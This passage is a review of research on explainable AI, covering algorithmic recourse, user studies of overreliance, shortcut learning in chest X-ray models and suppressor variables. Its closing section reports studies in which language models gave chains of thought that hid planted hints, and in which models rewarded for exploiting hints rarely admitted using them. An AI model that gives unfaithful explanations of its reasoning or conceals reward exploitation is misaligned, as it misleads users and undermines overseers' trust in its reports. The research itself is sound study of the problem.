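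Improvement took more effort than following the counterfactual advice. In the programming data, getting a degree or more experience took about eight times as much, on a scale that the researchers chose. The experiments also gave the improvement method the correct causal model. A real employer would not have that model, so the method's near-perfect results don't show what applicants can expect.

König and colleagues add that gaming a model is not always wrong, for example if the model's task is itself morally questionable. Improvement advice also does not help someone contest a decision. If a model keeps a visitor out because of their country of origin, advice to get vaccinated hides the objectionable reason. To contest the decision, the visitor needs an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached it. Advice on how to qualify must instead reflect what affects the real outcome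 that the model is meant to predict, so it may have to leave out features that the model relied on.

### When the model changes

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and an applicant may need months or years to follow advice. In the simulations above, on three of the four datasets, refitted models accepted only 60–76% of people who had followed counterfactual advice. These models were trained on the same data as the original, so the drop was not due to changes in the world. On the Covid data, the refitted models accepted everyone who had followed the advice, but the advice led to no improvement. Advice can therefore keep working after a model is refitted even if it only games the model.

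Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours applicants with busy GitHub accounts. Rejected applicants can use tools that generate activity automatically. Suppose that 90 of 100 past applicants with busy accounts were good programmers, and the model accepts any group in which at least half are good. If 81 unqualified people now use such tools, only 90 of the 181 applicants with busy accounts are good programmers, or 49.7%. A retrained model that looked only at this feature would reject the whole group, including the 90 good programmers.

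Advice to get a master's degree is more durable. Studying teaches people to program, so the degree will probably still improve an applicant's chances after the model is retrained. König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice can become invalid if it tells people to change effects of the outcome, and even if those effects only influence which action the program recommends. In their experiments, counterfactual advice and causal advice aimed at acceptance often invalidated themselves, while improvement advice stayed valid across a wide range of simulated settings.

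Applicants who improve may still be refused if places are limited. When ten jobs are available and every rejected applicant gets a degree, the employer still hires ten people. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a program to predict how its own recommendations will change the pool of applicants. The program then gives advice meant to remain valid for a set period, so it recommends larger improvements if the threshold is likely to rise.

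Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could contractually promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions by a certain date. This would protect applicants if the model is retrained, but the lender would bear the cost of bad advice. The promise would commit the lender to decisions it knows are wrong if the advice only helps people game the model. If following the advice makes people likely to repay, the lender would want to approve most of them anyway.

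## User studies: do explanations help people predict and correct a model?

Researchers can test predictive reliability by asking people to predict a model's answers. This is much faster than waiting to see whether a lender's advice works for an applicant, which may take months. Researchers can also test whether people who have an explanation notice when the model is wrong. An explanation can improve people's predictions without helping them notice errors, or the reverse.

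### Testing whether people can predict a model

People can score well on a simulatability test without understanding the model. The LIME explanations in these studies include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an input can read off the model's prediction. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by working out the true answer themselves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests that rule out both shortcuts.

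In *forward simulation*, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs again. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted the model's answer to an edited version of that input, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the true answer did not help. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measured the effect of the explanations.

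Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 of these tests and made 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested LIME, three other kinds of explanation, and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule, and the model will very probably give the same answer for other inputs that satisfy it. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows edits that would change the answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and participants' average ratings of the explanations out of 7.

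| Explanation | Film reviews: change | Film reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income. When the results were grouped by dataset, only LIME's improvement on income was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When they were grouped by type of test, only prototypes produced a significant improvement, of 9.5 points on counterfactual simulation. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. The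 intervals were also too wide to rule out benefits from the other methods.

An explanation can leave people guessing when it doesn't apply to a new input. In one example, a model classified a film review as positive, and Anchor's rule for that prediction contained only the word "bittersweet". An edited version of the review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't be used to predict the model's answer. The model changed its answer to negative, but participants who had seen explanations of various kinds predicted this in only 7 of 13 responses.

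Participants rated whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They rated the composite highly on income, where it barely helped them. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income was similar. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly linked, but ratings cannot replace the test because they measure how well people think they understand the model, and people may be mistaken.

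### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people predict and correct a model in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while another used eight. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The amounts were the model itself, so they were a completely faithful explanation. The two versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

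In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

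The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the amounts the model added could have spotted this mistake, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

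In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Anchoring might have explained the earlier results, because people who could accurately predict the model's inflated price may have stuck to the number they had just written down. The fourth experiment therefore didn't ask participants to predict the model's price. People who saw the model's workings still corrected its mistake less, so anchoring on their prediction was not the whole cause. The difference disappeared again when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

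The experiments show that an accurate explanation can help people predict a model while making them worse at correcting it. To catch the model's mistake, people had to pay attention to the apartment, not just to the formula they needed to predict the model. The experiments covered one simple model and people with no special expertise, so other settings may differ.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

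*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting its right advice. Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in most of them the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Agreeing with the AI every time would have raised people's score to 87%, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree more often would have improved their decisions.

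*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed the AI's advantage in accuracy by using questions on which it was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers, and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

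People who saw the AI's answer and confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. With LIME's highlights added, accuracy was 88%. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

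Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer made people 5% more accurate. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and became more sceptical. Explanations may therefore do less harm when people could have spotted the error anyway.

The researchers wrote an LSAT argument for each option, including the wrong ones, in the style of a test-preparation book. These arguments had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answers. Some participants saw the argument for the AI's answer, and also the one for its second choice when its confidence was low. Of these participants, 63% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate than the confidence-only group.

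An explanation may not need any content to gain trust. Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a program that recommended meals to 30 people. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received "placebic" explanations, which were phrased as reasons but conveyed no information. People reported about as much trust with placebic explanations as with real ones. The study was small and measured reported trust, so it does not show how often people would have followed bad advice.

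### Explanations that make checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as doing the task. Someone checking a written argument about a passage, for example, still has to read the passage.

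In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, because checking the AI's explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Making explanations easier to follow reduced it further, as did paying people more for correct answers. In the last study, people also placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with hard mazes.

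Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried other ways of making people think, such as having them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge explanations by satisfaction.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes the maze result, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. A highlighted path makes it easy to confirm that a maze has an exit, because anyone can trace it. Highlighted words in a review describe how the model reached its answer but do not show that the answer is right. A path also cannot show that a maze has no exit, since another route may exist even if the highlighted one runs through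 a wall.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. People working with an AI fell short of this in 21 cases and achieved it in three with or without explanations. In the remaining five, explanations appeared to help. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in all five of those cases and in none of the other 24.

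The pattern is striking, but the results may have influenced Fok and Weld's judgements about which explanations allowed verification. Written arguments are harder to classify than a path through a maze, and Fok and Weld decided that they allowed verification in some question-answering studies but not in others. Two of the five successes involved interactive explanations, in which people could question a language model. Asking follow-up questions may have helped them check its answers, but it also meant that more than the explanation had changed.

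Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to the quality of people's decisions. This is right for the maze, because a valid path proves that there is an exit even if the AI found it by luck or drew it after guessing the answer. The path is evidence about the maze, so it doesn't need to meet any of the three requirements for trusting an explanation of a system. It justifies accepting this answer but gives little reason to trust the AI on the next maze.

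When people cannot check an answer directly, they may have to judge the system instead, and then the faithfulness of its explanations matters again. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict whether it will work elsewhere. The students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier were judging the system in this way.

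### Should explanations aim to be convincing?

Many researchers treat plausibility as a goal. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) report that plausibility was the most common criterion in a review of 181 papers that introduced explanation methods and tested them quantitatively, with 68 papers measuring it. They argue that researchers should stop choosing or training explanation methods for their plausibility, even if the explanations are also faithful.

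Their main argument is about wrong answers. If a method makes all its explanations more convincing, people will accept more of the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers. Suppose that an AI is right with probability *m*, a person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the person accepts a share *p* of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are correct. The person decides the rest alone. Then

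accuracy together = p · m + (1 − p) · h

If a person accepts an AI's right and wrong answers at the same rate, their accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and their own, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and the person would be right on 75. Accepting 90% of the AI's answers gives 79.5 correct decisions on average, and more convincing explanations could raise this to 80 at most, by getting the person to accept every answer. But if the person accepted 95% of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones, they would accept 76 right answers and decide 14 cases alone. They would get 10.5 of those 14 right on average, for a total of 86.5.

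The proof assumes that people accept or reject an answer based only on how plausible its explanation is. But someone who knows which cases they find difficult could accept advice only on those. They could then do better than either they or the AI would alone, without recognising any of the AI's mistakes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model of how people use advice is very simple.

User studies still support the worry that explanations can lead people to agree with a model even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers in two of three tasks. In Jin and colleagues' data from 35 neurosurgeons, doctors who agreed with an AI had rated its explanations as more plausible on average.

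Two of their other arguments are weaker. They compared 16 methods of making heat maps for brain scans and found that the more plausible methods produced more misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong answers. This is close to true by definition, since a method that makes every explanation more plausible also makes explanations of wrong answers more plausible. They also argue that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness because the two are independent once the explanation is fixed. But two examiners who mark the same essay separately are also independent in this sense, and a high mark from one still makes a high mark from the other more likely. Jacovi and Goldberg make the better argument that readers cannot judge whether an explanation matches a process they do not know.

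Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as a signal of whether an answer is right. An explanation helps people check an answer if it looks convincing when the answer is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. The maze path has this property because anyone who follows a false path will hit a wall. Their proposal is therefore close to Fok and Weld's, and it explains why easily checked explanations can help even though merely convincing ones often do not.

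In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain recommendations in everyday terms. They originally put "contextual plausibility" ahead of strict correspondence with the algorithm. The six nursing staff they interviewed in Germany wanted short, concrete explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague, and none asked how the model worked. The proposal is worth taking seriously partly because an accurate explanation doesn't help someone who cannot understand it.

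In one example, an AI recommends reducing a patient's blood pressure medication. A conventional explanation scores three factors: +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney function. In the proposed alternative, a nurse reads that the patient's blood pressure readings have been good and her kidney function has declined. This version is much easier to understand, but it leaves out age, which had the second-largest score. If positive scores favour the reduction, it also presents the blood pressure readings as a reason for the reduction when they counted against it.

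In a stricter 2026 revision of the paper, Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out detail but not to give reasons that the model does not support, and they call fidelity "non-negotiable" as the stakes rise. Their original example would probably fail this standard. The revision also removes much of the conflict with Jin and colleagues, since both now hold that plausibility cannot replace accuracy.

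The newer studies that the revision cites give further reason for caution. According to the revision, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2026) found that numerical explanations, such as measures of certainty, could help people identify errors, while verbal explanations made people rely on the AI more and risked making them rely on it too much. Giving people both kinds increased blind trust. Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that people read more into easily understood explanations than was there, and often remained overconfident in their misreadings. These results fit the older ones, although fluent explanations from language models may affect people differently than highlighted words do.

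The interviews show what nurses would like, but given Hase and Bansal's results, we can't assume that people benefit most from the explanations they prefer. Some caregivers reported feeling more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they did not fully understand the system's logic. Meske and colleagues have not tested their designs on users. A suitable test would give nurses a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with and without the explanations, and count how many of each they accepted.

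## Medical AI: can tested accuracy replace explanation?

Doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands if trials show they work. Some philosophers and medical researchers want to apply the same standard to AI and think thorough testing makes explanations unnecessary. Chest X-ray models for COVID-19 are a good test of this view because researchers examined them using both explanations and data from other hospitals.

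### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported AI models that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of them had collected their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. They built a similar dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of a label, would separate positive from negative X-rays perfectly.

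They trained neural networks like the published ones on this data. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on their own data and badly elsewhere, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region. The researchers checked some less worrying explanations, but simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

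The outside test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Heat maps suggested some possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

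DeGrave and colleagues then changed the X-rays directly. Replacing a marker with one in the style more common among positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position. These interventions are better evidence than the heat maps, but without the heat maps the researchers might not have known what to change.

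Outside testing can also miss a shortcut that exists in both datasets. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex well in both. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could score well by using sex instead of signs of disease. The difference in patient positioning did carry over from one dataset to the other. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of the networks' performance to genuine signs of COVID-19 and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

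Their case shows that explanations are useful, but not that they are necessary, because researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If one of these classifiers can tell a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the dataset contains the shortcut that classifier looks for. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But someone has to think of a shortcut before building a classifier to find it, whereas a heat map can draw attention to one that nobody had considered.

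### The case for relying on tests

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, long before anyone knew how it worked. Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that London's main concern was harm to patients. If doctors choose a less accurate model because they can explain it, some diseases will go undiagnosed and some patients will have unnecessary tests. This argument has less force if accurate models can also be explainable, and Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

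Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in 2021, calling explanation a "false hope" for medical AI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw on their work and give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades because of clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not completely understood. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues for the point that people who read a heat map tend to assume the model used whatever they themselves would have considered important.

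Durán and Jongsma (2021) gave this position a philosophical basis, which they call *computational reliabilism*. On their view, a doctor is justified in believing an AI's output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor could therefore trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system without knowing how the system calculated it.

Reliability here depends on test scores, on how developers wrote and maintained the software, and on expert knowledge of the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

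This stricter definition would also exclude the X-ray networks, but only after someone discovered that they used the markers. Experts can reject the face-rating system without examining it, because a face is its only input. An X-ray contains both relevant and irrelevant information, so experts need to find out which information a network uses. Durán and Jongsma are unclear about whether this is required. Ferrario and Loi point out that Durán and Jongsma describe transparency both as "not always necessary" and as necessary but insufficient. They think the first description fits Durán and Jongsma's theory better.

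*Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends a similar position by distinguishing the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that make it a good one. An explanation has to give the reasons that led to the decision, which current methods often fail to do. The paper argues that the reasons that make a decision good are enough to justify a model and make it worthy of trust.

### When conditions change

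A model's good record is evidence of how it performs under the conditions in which it was tested. Watson (2022) gives a well-known example in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*. A model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die was very accurate, but it gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and quickly sent these patients to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate, and the model learned its prediction from that lower rate.

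If a hospital used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it might send asthma patients elsewhere. The prediction would then become false, because those patients would no longer get the extra care that had made it accurate. Tests on past patients would probably not reveal this problem, even with data from many other hospitals, because doctors there would also have given asthma patients extra care.

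The comparison with drugs is weak here. As Véliz and colleagues objected in 2021, aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. The pneumonia model could fail even if it was never updated, because its accuracy depended on what doctors did.

A trial of the model in use, followed by continued monitoring, as a defender of testing might propose, would eventually reveal the mistake, but perhaps only after some asthma patients had missed out on intensive care. The researchers found it beforehand by inspecting what the model had learned. They could recognise it as a mistake because doctors already understood the danger of asthma, so inspection would work less well for a disease whose causes are unknown, the situation London had in mind.

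### Testing doctors and AI together

In most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision, so an accurate AI does not guarantee accurate decisions. Buijsman uses this to argue that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations. Telling people how accurate an AI is may do little to change how they use it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

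A more accurate AI can even make decisions worse. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse and spent less time than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. Neither experiment involved doctors, but both give reason to doubt that a hospital can judge its decisions by the AI's test score.

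These results do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman acknowledges that current explanations usually fall short. Buijsman would give AI a supporting role, in which it can remain opaque because doctors can explain their final decision without referring to how it works.

Ferrario and Loi are more hopeful about explanations when patients have to trust a doctor and an AI as a pair. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows that the AI relied mainly on pixels far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the AI is probably wrong in this case and sticks with their own diagnosis.

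In this example, the explanation makes the doctor and AI more reliable as a pair by making the doctor trust the AI less. Ferrario and Loi add that patients rarely have access to test results for a particular doctor working with a particular AI, so knowing that the doctor can examine the AI's explanations could be a useful substitute.

Explanations are a good substitute for tested accuracy only if doctors can use them to catch the AI's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Afroogh and colleagues report that the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received biased AI advice with explanations, and that the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased advice could have lowered accuracy even without the explanations, so the fall does not show that the explanations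 did harm. But the study is evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, and unlike most of the user studies described earlier, it involved clinicians making diagnoses.

### Variables that correct other variables

The dermatologist assumes there is no good reason for an AI to use pixels outside the lesion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be wrong. A model may need a variable that is unrelated to the disease to help correct one that is related. Statisticians call the unrelated variable a *suppressor variable*.

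One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also tends to rise with age, so the same reading can mean different things in different people. Let *y* be the part of the reading that indicates disease, *x₂* the usual pressure at the patient's age, and *x₁* the measured pressure. Then

x₁ = y + x₂

and a model can recover *y* exactly by calculating

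x₁ − x₂ = (y + x₂) − x₂ = y

This is the formula that Haufe and colleagues use, with one sign changed to suit blood pressure. Suppose that two patients have the same reading:

| Patient | Measured pressure (x₁) | Usual pressure at that age (x₂) | Model's output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 135 | 115 | 20 |
| Aged 70 | 135 | 135 | 0 |

The model correctly treats only the younger patient's reading as a sign of disease. It gives blood pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −1, so an explanation based on these weights ranks the two as equally important. But age by itself is unrelated to whether a patient has the disease.

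The explanation correctly describes what causes the model's output. If a clerk entered the younger patient's age as 70, the output would fall from 20 to 0. But if the patient actually grew older, the usual and measured pressures would rise together and the output would stay at 20. As with advice on how to get a loan, changing an input can have a different effect from changing the person it describes.

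A doctor who did not know that age was irrelevant might conclude from this explanation that growing older protects against the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes another risk, that a doctor who knew age was irrelevant might reject a good model because it uses age.

Haufe and colleagues list many methods that can assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. Deletion tests do not reveal the problem, because the model does perform worse without the suppressor. Using a simple model does not avoid it either, since the weights are easy to misinterpret even in the model above, which is just a subtraction.

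They argue that explanations used to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments should meet a condition called the *statistical association property*. If *e_j* is the importance score of feature *x_j*, the condition is

e_j is non-zero ⇒ x_j is statistically associated with y

In the example, any method that gives age a non-zero score fails. One method that passes, called Pattern, scores each feature by its own relationship with the output of a linear model. Age is unrelated to the output here, so its score is zero.

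This is a sensible condition for learning about the disease, but it does not ensure that an explanation is accurate about the model. Like the conditional version of Shapley values, Pattern would attribute importance to the wolf even if the classifier used only snow. A hospital also could not use it to learn how much an error in a patient's recorded age could matter. As Watson argues, people need to decide whether they are asking about a model or about the system it describes.

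Suppressors also complicate the evidence from heat maps. Pixels far from a skin lesion might help a model correct for the lighting, so the dermatologist could be wrong to dismiss its answer. The X-ray networks might also have used the image edges legitimately. Even the marker swaps show only that the markers affected the output. The case that the markers were a shortcut also depends on the facts that their style differed between positive and negative X-rays and that performance fell where this difference did not hold.

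Nobody knows how often this problem arises in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says the problem's effect is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data for which researchers know the right explanation.

### The call to move from explanation to verification

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers that includes Ghassemi and Haufe, want to end the use of post-hoc explanations to build users' trust. They propose that qualified experts instead verify AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Expert panels would set tests for each field, certify systems that pass, and keep records of the systems' accuracy. Patients would rely on certified systems as they rely on prescriptions, without having to understand how the systems work.

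They support this partly with a logical argument about the many explanation methods that use a simple model to explain a complex one. They argue that if the simple model is completely faithful, it makes the complex model understandable and no separate explanation is needed. If it is not completely faithful, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

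The argument leaves out a way to stop the regress. Researchers can measure how often the simple model's predictions match the complex model's outputs, which does not require a third model. Like a medical test, an explanation can be useful even if it has known errors. The stronger objection is that developers rarely measure these errors in practice.

Afroogh and colleagues do not extend their criticism to simple models that people can understand directly, and they accept that such models may be preferable when they perform well enough. They also want developers to keep using explanation tools to find faults, improve models and evaluate safety, which they call "model-centered interpretability". This would include most of what DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray networks. Afroogh and colleagues therefore disagree with supporters of explanation mainly about what to show doctors and patients.

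Verification has limits even for that purpose. An expert can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy, but cannot check a prediction of next year's risk before deciding on treatment. The expert then has to rely on evidence about the system, including evidence of whether its past accuracy is likely to continue. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert panels could also cause delays, reflect the biases of their profession, or be influenced by powerful interests. A panel would also need to choose its tests well. If it tested an X-ray network only at hospitals where the same shortcut worked, it could certify a network that had learned little about the disease.

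## Language models explaining their own answers

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a language model can ask the same model for its reasons and get them in fluent medical English. Researchers call this a *self-explanation*. Some self-explanations list the words that mattered or state what would have changed the answer. Another form is the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Users can get a self-explanation without a separate explanation method or access to the model's parameters.

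### Why self-explanations are so convincing

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes the plausibility of these explanations to how developers train the models. A language model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, including many explanations. Developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its responses, which makes its writing resemble human reasoning more closely. No one at either stage compares an explanation with the calculation that produced the answer, and the raters could not, because they see only the text. A heat map sometimes looks wrong, as when it highlights the marker on an X-ray, but a model that has learned from doctors' writing will usually cite the symptoms a doctor would cite, even if something else decided its answer.

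Developers also train many recent models by rewarding correct final answers. This gives the chain of thought a function, because each new word depends partly on the words the model has already written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to make this extra reasoning true.

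In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models relied on their written reasoning by cutting a chain of thought short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that part of the text. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues found this reliance varied substantially between tasks.

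Some chains of thought are visibly incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. That number cannot have come from the written steps. A model can also give a false account of how it added two numbers, even if the sum is right.

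Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject. They estimate that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that a chain of thought reveals a model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Hints planted in the question

Researchers can catch a false self-explanation only if they know of something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted such an influence. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, and the models often chose that position for the next question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and instead gave reasons for whichever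 option they had chosen.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, so that B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation is convincing by itself, but a reader who sees both can tell that neither gives the whole reason.

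*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's guess and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to Young, the same study also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

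Later studies suggest that these percentages depend heavily on the model and the method. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

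The result also depends on how researchers judge whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Redwood Research could not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1. It got a rate close to the published one with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 classified far more of the same responses as acknowledging the hint.

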